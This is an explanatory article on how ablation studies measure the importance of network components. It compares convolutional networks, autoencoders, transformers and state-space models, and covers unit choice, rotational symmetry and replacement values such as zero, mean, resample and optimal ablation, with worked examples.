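# Comparing Ablation-Based Explanations Across Neural Network Architectures

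## What an ablation measures

Ablation is a way to find out what one part of a system does by removing it, running the system again and measuring how much worse it performs. In a neural network, the part may be a single neuron, a filter in an image classifier, a layer of a language model or a patch of the input. Researchers use ablation to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs and to find parts they can delete to save computation. They also use it to compare different kinds of network, which is harder. The same removal procedure produces a number for both an image classifier and a language model, but the two networks work differently inside, so the numbers may not measure the same thing.

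### From brains to networks

Ablation began in neuroscience, where experimenters damage a small area of tissue under controlled conditions and observe which abilities suffer. One example in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) comes from work on cats, in which removing certain cells of the visual cortex revealed their role in ocular dominance, the preference of cortical neurons for signals from one eye.

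Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" into computing in a tutorial on speech recognition in the mid-1970s. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) summarises his point that even when people have built a system from modules, they may not know how much each module contributes. Removing a module and rerunning the system gives an answer, provided the system still works to some degree without it. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky applied the idea to neural networks in *Skeletonization*. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, and removed the units that scored lowest.

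Today the word covers two kinds of experiment. Engineers who propose a new design often retrain it from scratch without a component to show that the component helps. Researchers who want to explain a trained network remove the component without retraining. The results can disagree sharply. DETR is a network that locates and labels objects in photographs, with an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that produces the boxes. Its designers found that leaving out every encoder block before training lowered average precision by only 3.9 points, while reading predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the decoder's attention layers to be the sensitive part of the trained network. But zeroing half of the attention weights in the trained encoder lowered their measure of box overlap by 39 points, more than the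 same change did anywhere in the decoder. The 3.9 and 39 aren't directly comparable because the interventions and measures differ, but the order of importance was reversed. A plausible reason is that a network can learn to compensate for a missing part only during training.

### The damage formula

For a trained network, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the quantity that most studies compute as a difference:

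damage = P(ablated model) − P(full model)

P is the performance measure the experimenter picks, usually a loss, which grows as the output gets worse. With a loss, positive damage means the network does worse without the unit. The subtraction is meaningful when the experimenter changes only the unit and replaces it with a value that carries no information about the current input.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the logic of ablation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two situations differ in only one respect and have different outcomes, that respect contributed to the difference in outcome.

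Meyes and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and ten outputs. It classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. They then ablated the units of the first hidden layer one at a time, setting all of a unit's incoming weights to zero and rerunning the test each time. Because the network had no bias terms, the ablated unit always outputs zero, which is equivalent to deleting it. Let P be the percentage of images the network gets wrong. P is 5.4 for the full network and 49.9 without unit 12, so the damage is 44.5 percentage points.

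| Unit removed | Damage (points of accuracy lost) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mostly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | mostly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

Unit 19 is the easiest of these to describe because it matters almost exclusively for one digit, but it is far from the most important. Unit 3's damage is 25.4 over all digits but −5.7 when P is the error on fives alone, so the network classifies fives better without it.

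Li and Janson would measure P in yet another way, by comparing the ablated model's output with the full model's output rather than with the correct label. If the loss is zero when the two outputs agree, the second term of the formula is zero and damage can never be negative. A unit whose removal fixes mistakes then counts as important, because removing it changes the network's output.

### Four kinds of network

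A *convolutional network* is the classic design for images. Each layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond wherever a certain pattern appears, such as an edge at a particular angle. Each filter produces one feature map, the grid of its values at every position. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the last layers turn the result into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object.

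An *autoencoder* learns to reproduce its own input. In the basic design, an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. Each number in the code is a latent dimension. Interpretability researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which take another network's activations as input and split them into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

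A *transformer* processes a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces or patches of an image, and holds a vector of numbers for each. The vectors pass through a long stack of blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Around every block runs a residual connection: the block receives x and computes f(x), and the network passes on x + f(x). If someone removes the block, x still gets through. (Many convolutional networks have residual connections too, but the older ones do not, and there the removal of a whole layer cuts the only path.)

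Transformers are the industry standard, but attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. *State-space models*, of which the Mamba family is the best known, replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, the state h. Lahoti, Li and colleagues give the update used in Mamba-2 in their paper on its successor, *Mamba-3* (2026):

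h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t · h_t

At step t, the layer shrinks the old state by a factor α_t between 0 and 1, adds the new input x_t, weighted by γ_t and B_t, and computes its output y_t from the state using C_t. These coefficients all depend on the current token, so the layer can keep its state at one token and discard most of it at the next. This state-space component is called a mixer because, like attention, it combines information from different positions. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes two smaller parts around the mixer in Mamba-2, a short local memory that feeds the state update and an input-dependent term that scales the output. Developers have also built large hybrid models that combine such layers with attention.

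### Five choices

Covert and colleagues sorted 26 methods for explaining a model by its inputs according to three choices: how the method removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. By recombining the options, they built more than 60 new methods. Work on the inside of a network adds two more choices, for five in all: which part counts as the unit and which reference data to run. Li and Janson see no consensus on best practice. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the output measure and the way of corrupting the input in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, they reached different conclusions in several settings about which components were important.

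Comparing architectures adds a further difficulty, because the same nominal choice can produce a different intervention in each. Choosing which unit to remove is already hard within one architecture, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, treats it as an open question in which every option has advantages and drawbacks. "One block" is a natural unit in both a transformer and a Mamba model. But the original design in *Mamba* (2023) merges the state-space mixer and the feed-forward part into a single block, so removing one block removes two functions that a transformer keeps separate. Fixing a percentage of weights does not solve the problem either. Hütten and colleagues zeroed the same shares of attention weights in DETR and in a successor, Deformable DETR, whose encoder receives an input 6.5 times larger. They expected larger losses in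 the successor because each zeroed weight affects more intermediate results there. The successor was in fact more robust, but that does not show that the two interventions were equal in size.

An ablation replaces a unit's value with zero, an average, the unit's value on another input or a fitted constant. The same replacement can mean different things for different kinds of unit. For example, zero may mean "pattern absent" for a filter but nothing special for a latent dimension.

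A classifier has an accuracy, an autoencoder has a reconstruction error and a language model has a next-token loss, so the output measure often has to change with the architecture. Mozer and Smolensky found that the choice of measure can change the result even within one small network. Their network had four binary inputs and had to switch its output on when inputs A and B were both on or, as an exception, when all four were off. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and another the exception. When they measured error as the distance from the target, the rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the figures were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked higher. They had estimated relevance from a derivative to save computing time, and the derivative of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output nears its target. The network learned the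 exception last, so that case had the most error left and dominated the estimate. Removing the units instead of estimating the effect might not have reversed the order, but many fast methods rely on derivatives in the same way.

Averaging an ablation's effect over all inputs can hide a gain on some of them, as it did for unit 3 in the digit network. The result also depends on whether the experimenter removes units singly or in groups. In the same network, removing pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately.

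The result of an ablation also depends on the reference data that supply the replacement activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations hold several facts at once: the text is English, it concerns a particular landmark, and it states a location. Zeroing a unit harms the model's output if the unit carries any of these facts. Replacing the unit's activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" tests only whether it carries information about the landmark. The results hold only for the kind of prompt used in the experiment. An image classifier and a language model have no inputs in common, so they cannot be compared on the same reference data.

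Even when all five choices match, removal may change more than the unit, which breaks Mill's condition. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes this in sequence labelers, networks that assign a label to each element of a sequence. Some of these networks rescale their activations using statistics computed over the whole sequence, which carry information from one position to another. Ablating a component in such a network also removes this shared path, so the measured damage includes the loss of both. Under that kind of normalisation, the damage measured by ablation and by retraining without the component differed by roughly a factor of ten. Two networks with the same component could therefore show very different damage because of how they normalise.

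### Three senses of "comparable"

People who call two ablation results comparable can mean different things. The strictest meaning is that *the numbers share a scale*, so that a damage of 10 in one network is twice a damage of 5 in the other. Accuracy and reconstruction error don't share a scale. Even when two classifiers are both measured by accuracy, their scales can differ. The digit network would still get about 10% right by guessing, so it has about 85 points to lose, while a classifier with a thousand categories can fall almost to zero.

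A looser requirement is that *the rankings correspond*, meaning that the layers whose removal does the most damage in one network are the counterparts of those whose removal does the most damage in the other. Mozer and Smolensky's trimming procedure used only the order, though they noted that the magnitudes might also hold useful information. Comparing rankings still requires matching units across the two networks, and between architectures relative depth is often the only basis for matching them.

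In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) ask whether tools built for transformers "silently measure something else" in state-space models. They ranked the layers of both kinds of model by how much the loss rises when the network bypasses each layer, and again by how much each layer's weights change in fine-tuning. In every transformer they tested up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings ran in opposite directions, with bypassing early layers doing the most damage and late layers changing the most. In the Mamba-style models the rankings tended to agree, but the correlation was about zero in Falcon-Mamba-7B (−0.02), as it was in the two largest transformers. Even with the same formula, then, a high damage ranking suggests that fine-tuning will change a layer relatively little in a mid-sized transformer but relatively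 much in most of the Mamba-style models.

Most readers of an ablation study want to know what the ablated part does. Results are comparable in this sense if the same conclusion about function follows from the same pattern of damage, which doesn't require a common scale. Suppose removing a filter ruins a classifier's performance only on images of the digit 1, and removing a latent dimension ruins an autoencoder's reconstruction of only those images. Both units carry information specific to that digit, even though nobody can say which loss is larger.

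A comparison can also fail when the scale is shared. Hütten and colleagues tested DETR and two successors on the same images with the same measures. Zeroing half of the weights in the attention layers that connect decoder to encoder lowered DETR's box overlap by 26 points. In the successors, they found signs that these layers were redundant. Since the drops are on one scale, it is fair to conclude that the ablation harms DETR more. But this doesn't settle whether the layers contribute less in the newer models, because a small drop can have more than one explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the output. Removing one changes nothing, just as if it had been idle, and the experimenter can discover its role only by removing both.

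## Choosing the unit to remove

A trained network is a long list of weights with no marked boundaries between parts, so the analyst has to choose them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, describe a network as a graph of simple functions and note that complex networks often allow several such graphs. For a transformer, the parts could be whole attention blocks, individual weights, or attention heads, which run side by side within a block, each with its own pattern of which tokens draw on which. The choice determines which ablations are possible and so limits what an ablation study can find.

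### What one unit contains

Removing a filter erases an entire feature map, because the network reuses the filter's weights at every position. Removing a latent dimension from an ordinary autoencoder often takes away only one number per input. A transformer applies the same weight matrix to every token, and each row of the matrix produces one number per token, so a row is probably the closest thing a transformer has to a filter. An attention head is much larger, with its own share of four matrices.

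Units differ greatly in size. The table compares ResNet-50, a convolutional network with residual connections, with ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits an image into 196 patches and adds one token to collect the result. The figures are based on the standard designs and exclude bias terms.

| Unit | Weights it contains | Numbers it produces per image |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in ResNet-50's first layer | 147 | 12,544 |
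| 3×3 filter in ResNet-50's last stage | 4,608 | 49 |
| Row in the first feed-forward layer of a ViT-B/16 block | 768 | 197 |
| Attention head in ViT-B/16 | 196,608 | 12,608 |
| Latent dimension of an ordinary autoencoder | varies | 1 |

Even "one filter" means different things near the input and near the output of the same network. Latent dimensions also vary between models. In some image autoencoders, the code is a grid, and a latent channel behaves much like a feature map. A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model usually produces one value per latent for every token.

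The word "unit" can hide differences in what is being removed. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use it for both a single neuron in a simple network and a whole feature map in a convolutional one. This doesn't affect their main comparisons, which are between networks of the same design. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks with identical layers, so a unit was the same kind of thing in all of them.

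### How the count changes the damage

Shah and colleagues count 2,306 filters in a ResNet-18 (2,344 in their appendix), 22,720 in a ResNet-50 and 82,944 weight rows in a ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks with 6,912 rows each. The language model GPT-2 has 12 blocks of the same dimensions, but they count only 64,512 weight vectors in it, probably because the public GPT-2 code stores its matrices transposed. A row in that code holds the weights from one input, while a row in the ViT holds the weights into one output. Counting rows of the transposed matrices gives exactly 64,512.

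The average damage per unit depends on these counts. The ResNet-50 classifies 75.4% of its test images correctly and the ViT-B/16 80.7%, while guessing among the thousand categories would give 0.1%. If the damage from removing each unit added up to all of the network's accuracy above guessing, an average filter in the ResNet-50 would account for 0.0033 percentage points and an average row in the ViT for 0.0010. Filters would then look more than three times as important as rows.

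Shah and colleagues grouped rows in tens for Phi-2, a larger language model, to keep the number of units manageable. Grouping the ViT's rows the same way makes an average unit account for 0.0097 points, about three times as much as a filter. This reverses the order of the two networks, although neither has changed.

The choice of unit can greatly affect an average score because it determines the divisor. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts either 239,616 feed-forward neurons or 234 components in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The second figure matches eight attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of 26 layers. An average over the neurons has a divisor 1,024 times larger than an average over the components. With the latents of sparse autoencoders as units, there is no fixed divisor, because only latents whose activations differ between the original and altered prompts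 can receive a non-zero score. Between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents receive one on a given example.

Removing a fixed share of the units makes the amount removed depend less on how many units the network is divided into. Shah and colleagues ablated random sets of 5% of the units in both large image networks to fit a regression that predicts the effect of removing any set. Each set contained 1,136 filters in one network and 4,147 rows in the other. If they had grouped the rows in tens, 5% of the groups would still have contained about 4,147 rows.

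The assumption that damage adds up failed for pairs of units in the digit network, and it can fail by much more in a language model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and raises the probability of words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated and the full model give every next token the same probability. Removing any one of the six neurons does almost nothing. Removing all six gives a median divergence of 4.99 and changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons leaves most predictions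 nearly unchanged.

The reverse test kept only these six neurons, plus four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053. This suggests that the six neurons account for most of the relevant computation in those layers, though removing them one at a time would not reveal this.

This is a good argument for treating the group as the unit, at least where researchers can find one, which so far is a minority of cases. A group of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%.

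### Rotating the code

For latent dimensions, the choice of axes can be arbitrary, which is a more serious problem than size. A small example shows how this affects ablation.

Take a linear autoencoder with two latents, z₁ and z₂, which reconstructs its data exactly as

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

The decoder is orthonormal, meaning that the directions d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and are at right angles. The latents z₁ and z₂ have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have variances 4 and 1. Setting z₁ to zero leaves an error of z₁d₁, whose squared length is z₁². The average of z₁² is the variance of z₁, so the damage is 4. Setting z₂ to zero does damage of 1, which suggests that the first latent is four times as important.

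Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

and undo the rotation in the decoder by using the directions

e₁ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2,  e₂ = (d₂ − d₁)/√2

Multiplying out u₁e₁ + u₂e₂ gives z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, so the network computes the same function as before. But u₁ and u₂ each have a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Removing either latent now does damage of 2.5, so the two look equally important.

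More generally, after a rotation by any angle θ, removing the first latent does damage of 4cos²θ + sin²θ, which ranges from 1 to 4. Removing both latents always does damage of 5. The damage from removing the whole code therefore depends only on the function the network computes, while the split between the two latents depends on the coordinates chosen to write that function.

Rescaling, by contrast, does not change the effect of setting a latent to zero. If the latent is made ten times larger and its decoder weights ten times smaller, zeroing it removes the same contribution to the decoder's output.

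Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, use faces to illustrate how rotating the latents makes them harder to interpret. Suppose one latent holds the angle of the face, another skin brightness and another hair length. A rotation can turn the first latent into a mixture of 0.75 of the angle, 0.25 of the brightness and 0.61 of the hair length. Reconstruction is just as good, but no latent means anything on its own. A plain autoencoder's training objective depends only on reconstruction, so it does not favor the interpretable latents over the rotated ones.

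### Why filters keep their axes

The same trick fails on a typical convolutional layer because the layer is followed by an elementwise nonlinearity, a function applied separately to each filter's output. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

With ReLU, what a network computes depends on the filters' axes. Suppose two filters produce 3 and −1 at some position. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. If someone rotates the pair by 45 degrees first, as in the autoencoder, the values are about 1.41 and −2.83. ReLU turns them into 1.41 and 0, and rotating back gives 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 0. An experimenter can still reorder the filters, or multiply one by a positive constant and divide the weights that use it by the same constant, without changing what the network computes. Neither change affects the damage from setting a filter's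 output to zero.

In a transformer, the neurons inside each feed-forward layer have fixed axes, called a privileged basis, because the layer applies an elementwise nonlinearity to them, but the layer's output has no such basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether this difference matters in practice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", where the verb must be plural, and looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb when all other units are set to their average values. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the neurons inside the feed-forward layers than when they used the coordinates of those layers' outputs.

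Attention has a similar split. A head compares tokens by the dot product of two vectors, the query and the key, and passes on a third, the value. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged, and the head's output matrix can undo a rotation of its values. In ViT-B/16, 2,304 of the 6,912 rows in each block produce queries, keys and values. So a third of the 82,944 units in Shah and colleagues' count have the same freedom as the autoencoder's latents, and another equivalent set of weights could give each of them a different score. Rotations inside a head don't change its output, so the head as a whole doesn't have this problem. That is a reason to prefer heads to rows when comparing attention between models, even though heads are coarser.

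### How a variational autoencoder partly fixes its latents

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to its code during training. For each input, the encoder produces a mean and a variance for every latent, which define a distribution over codes called the posterior. The decoder receives a random draw from this distribution. A penalty in the training objective keeps the noise from shrinking to zero and pulls the latents towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

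None of this fixes the axes by itself. Rolínek and colleagues show that rotating the code leaves the objective unchanged as long as the posterior can rotate with it. But mainly for convenience, engineers almost always use a diagonal posterior, in which the noise in one latent is independent of the noise in the others. This choice breaks the rotational symmetry.

The earlier example shows how. In a VAE both latents would have a variance of about 1, so the decoder has to scale them by 2 and 1. Noise with variances a and b in the two latents then adds an average squared error of 4a + b. The penalty in effect fixes the product ab, say at 0.0001. The error is lowest, at 0.04, when a = 0.005 and b = 0.02, which puts less noise in the latent where it does more harm. After a rotation by 45 degrees, noise in either latent is equally harmful, and the error is 2.5a + 2.5b, which is at least 0.05. Training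 therefore pushes towards the unrotated code, because it gives a lower error for the same penalty.

Rolínek and colleagues prove a general version for nonlinear decoders. They assume that each latent is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores, which they found to hold for over 90% of training time in their experiments. Holding the other parts of the objective fixed, they show that the error from noise is smallest when small changes to different latents move the output in directions at right angles. The VAE then behaves locally like principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. (The ignored latents are another trap for averages, because removing one does no damage at all.)

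The fix is only partial. If both latents in the example had variance 4, every rotation would give the same loss and the axes would be arbitrary again. Real training also falls short of the optimum. On a dataset of simple drawn shapes, Rolínek and colleagues measured how far each decoder was from the ideal, where 0 is perfect and a random decoder scores 1.86. A plain autoencoder scored 1.62, a VAE 1.08 and a VAE with an adjusted penalty 0.76. When they allowed the noise in different latents to be correlated, the score rose to 1.73, which is good evidence that the diagonal posterior is responsible for the improvement. On handwritten digits the gap was smaller, with the VAE scoring 1.59 and the plain autoencoder 1.83.

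Ablating single latents is therefore easier to justify in a VAE than in a plain autoencoder. But the VAE's axes align with directions of variance, which may not match any concept a person would name.

### Neurons or directions

A neuron is well defined because its axis is fixed, but many neurons and filters respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Removing such a unit damages several functions at once. Researchers can instead remove a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. If a is the vector of a layer's activations and v is a direction of length 1, the ablation replaces a with a − (a·v)v. Removing a single neuron is the special case in which v points along one axis.

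Some of the evidence for directions comes from *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), a study of the first two layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. Many filters in these layers respond to edges, and earlier researchers had sorted them by hand. Dey and colleagues collected activations from about a million images and used independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to find 16 directions across the filters of each layer. These included directions for all seven properties they had expected, which were the frequency, angle and phase of edges and four colour contrasts. Each filter prefers a particular angle, so no single filter represents angle in general. Dey and colleagues judged the matches between directions and properties by eye. They also didn't ablate the directions, so the study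 doesn't measure how much the network depends on them.

In language models, the evidence is more mixed than it looked a few years ago. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The learned features did much better on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase. The feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. They also found that Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that each had other meanings, while the transcoder had features specifically for red that mixed two to four neurons.

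But many learned features turned out to be near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the tested models, these copies typically made up around half or more of all feature activations. They also accounted for much of the causal effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the features that matched a known set of addition neurons cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, roughly as few as with sparse autoencoder features.

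Neurons therefore seem to be reasonable units in the late layers of language models, especially when they are strongly active. Directions look better for rare concepts and probably for early layers. A network may still represent a concept even if an ablation study finds no important neuron for it.

### No canonical list of features

If learned directions are sometimes better units, it would help to have one correct list of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that such a list would have to be unique and complete, and that its members would have to be atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller features. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find this list.

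Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the insertion duplicated it. They found many latents of both kinds. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in the 768-latent autoencoder, whose errors were noticeably larger on text where that latent was active.

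Making the autoencoder bigger doesn't solve the problem, because larger ones combine features. A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 latents, broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Each latent had about four active parts on average. The parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact, but it casts doubt on whether the latents are atomic.

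Sparse autoencoders combine features because the training objective rewards using few latents at a time. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one to represent the same blue square.

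Suppose that all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, and that each attribute contributes 1 to the squared size of the activation. Removing "blue" from the small autoencoder causes an error of 1 on a third of inputs, so the average damage is 0.33. Removing "blue square" from the large one causes an error of 2 on a ninth of inputs, so the average damage is 0.22. Both autoencoders describe the same network perfectly, yet they give different units and different amounts of damage. Anyone comparing two architectures with sparse autoencoders therefore needs at least to match the dictionary sizes.

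Even when their sizes match, the units can differ between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and more than three quarters of those were near copies of single neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred.

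## Choosing what replaces the unit

After an experimenter removes a unit, the layers that read its output still need a number in its place, and no number is neutral by default. In one test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small set of components that seemed to drive a transformer's prediction and replaced the values of all the others. The transformer still made the same prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, and in 3% when they were the components' values on a different input.

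### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be the unit's value on input x, and let f(x, r) be the network's output on x when the experimenter sets the unit to r. The intact network's output is f(x, a(x)). The main methods differ only in how they choose r.

| Method | Replacement value r |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[a(X)], the unit's average over the reference data |
| Resample | a(X′), its value on another input X′ drawn at random |
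| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), its value on π(x), an edited version of x |
| Optimal | a* = argmin over r of E[L(f(X, r), f(X, a(X)))] |

E is an average over the reference data, and L is a loss that measures how far the ablated output is from the original. The a* in the last row is therefore the constant that changes the output least on average, as measured by L. It has no closed-form expression, so Li and Janson, who proposed the method, start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

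A common test case for counterfactual ablation is a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the language model GPT-2 small completes with "John". Only the names differ in the edited prompt, so copying a unit's value from it removes information about the original names and keeps most of the other information.

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement does not depend on the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original. It also requires someone to design suitable edits for each task. This makes architectures very hard to compare, since there is no obvious way to make an edit to a photograph equal in size to an edit to a sentence.

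Implementation details can also let information through. Li and Janson's prompts differ in length, and only the longest reaches the last position, so a mean taken separately at each position would equal that prompt's own value there. They avoided this by pooling the later positions. Resampling has a different weakness because the result depends on which replacement is drawn. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore draws one replacement per attention head and holds it fixed across the conditions it compares.

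### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson split the damage from a replacement into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the unit's information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by misleading information in the replacement. The replacement can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the other units and produce activations that never occurred in training.

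Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and one unit that carries all the information about which input is present. The intact network gives the correct label a probability of 1. Without that information, the sensible output is 0.5 for each label, and the KL divergence from the original output is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the unit's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Both cases remove the unit's information about the true input, so the difference is due to spoofing.

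The inserted value in this example is one the unit takes naturally. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes resampling as a way to keep activations within their normal distribution, but a value within that distribution can still be the wrong one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution, which can be harmless or harmful depending on how the rest of the network responds. Li and Janson argue that almost any internal ablation pushes activations outside this distribution, because the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of the one removed.

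To isolate deletion, Li and Janson look for the replacement that does the least damage without carrying any information about the input. They prove that no such replacement does better than the optimal constant. The proof is short. Let

g(r) = E[L(f(X, r), f(X, a(X)))]

be the average loss when the experimenter uses the same constant r on every input. By definition, g(a*) ≤ g(r) for every r. Now consider any method that draws its replacement R at random, independently of the input. Suppose that R comes out as some value r. Because of the independence, this outcome says nothing about which input is present, so the expected loss is still g(r). Averaging over all possible draws gives a damage of E[g(R)]. None of the values in this average is below g(a*), so the average can't be either:

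g(a*) ≤ E[g(R)]

Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which R always takes the same value. The argument fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement depends on the input. A counterfactual value could therefore do less damage than the optimal constant.

Li and Janson attribute any damage above the minimum to spoofing, since the optimal constant removes just as much information about the input. But the minimum may still include some spoofing, because every available value may be misleading to some degree.

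They then measured the size of the difference in practice by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn on the prompts about names.

| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
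| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, most of the damage in an ordinary ablation study of this model comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information. Zero ablation also gives the ranking that agrees least with that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods where a good edit exists. The optimal and counterfactual figures are close for the median component but far apart on average, so counterfactual ablation must do much more damage than optimal ablation for a minority of components.

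The choice of replacement also has a large effect when researchers replace many parts at once. Li and Janson searched for subnetworks of GPT-2 small that reproduce its behaviour on the same task with 1,000 of its 32,491 connections. The best subnetwork under optimal ablation had 32% less damage than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling.

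The optimal constant depends on the task, which limits these results. All the prompts have the same form, so a constant can encode that the sentence contains two names and ends just before one of them. The damage then reflects only what varies from prompt to prompt. The same is true of a mean taken over these prompts.

### The linear case

A unit with a linear effect on the output shows exactly how the methods differ. Suppose the unit produces one number a per input, with mean m and variance v over the reference data, and the output is wa + b, where b stands for everything else in the network. Replacing a with r changes the output by w(r − a). If the loss is squared error, the damage from a constant r is

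E[w²(r − a)²] = w²(v + (m − r)²)

Setting r to zero gives w²(v + m²). Setting it to the mean m gives w²v, the lowest value any constant can give. In resampling, r is drawn independently from the same distribution as a, so r − a has mean zero and variance 2v, which gives 2w²v.

The table compares two units that both have w = 1 and v = 1. The first has a mean of 3, like a filter that is often active. Its ReLU outputs can't be negative, so frequent activity puts the mean well above zero. The second has a mean of 0, like a typical latent of a variational autoencoder, because a training penalty pulls the mean toward zero.

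| Replacement | Damage | Filter (m = 3) | Variational latent (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | w²(v + m²) | 10 | 1 |
| Mean (also optimal) | w²v | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2w²v | 2 | 2 |

Zeroing the filter does ten times as much damage as zeroing the latent, although the two units vary equally and have the same weight. The extra 9 is w²m², the damage from losing a constant that the next layer could have stored in its bias. Zero ablation is therefore a different intervention in the two networks, removing the filter's average and variation but only the latent's variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same distinction for attention heads in language models.

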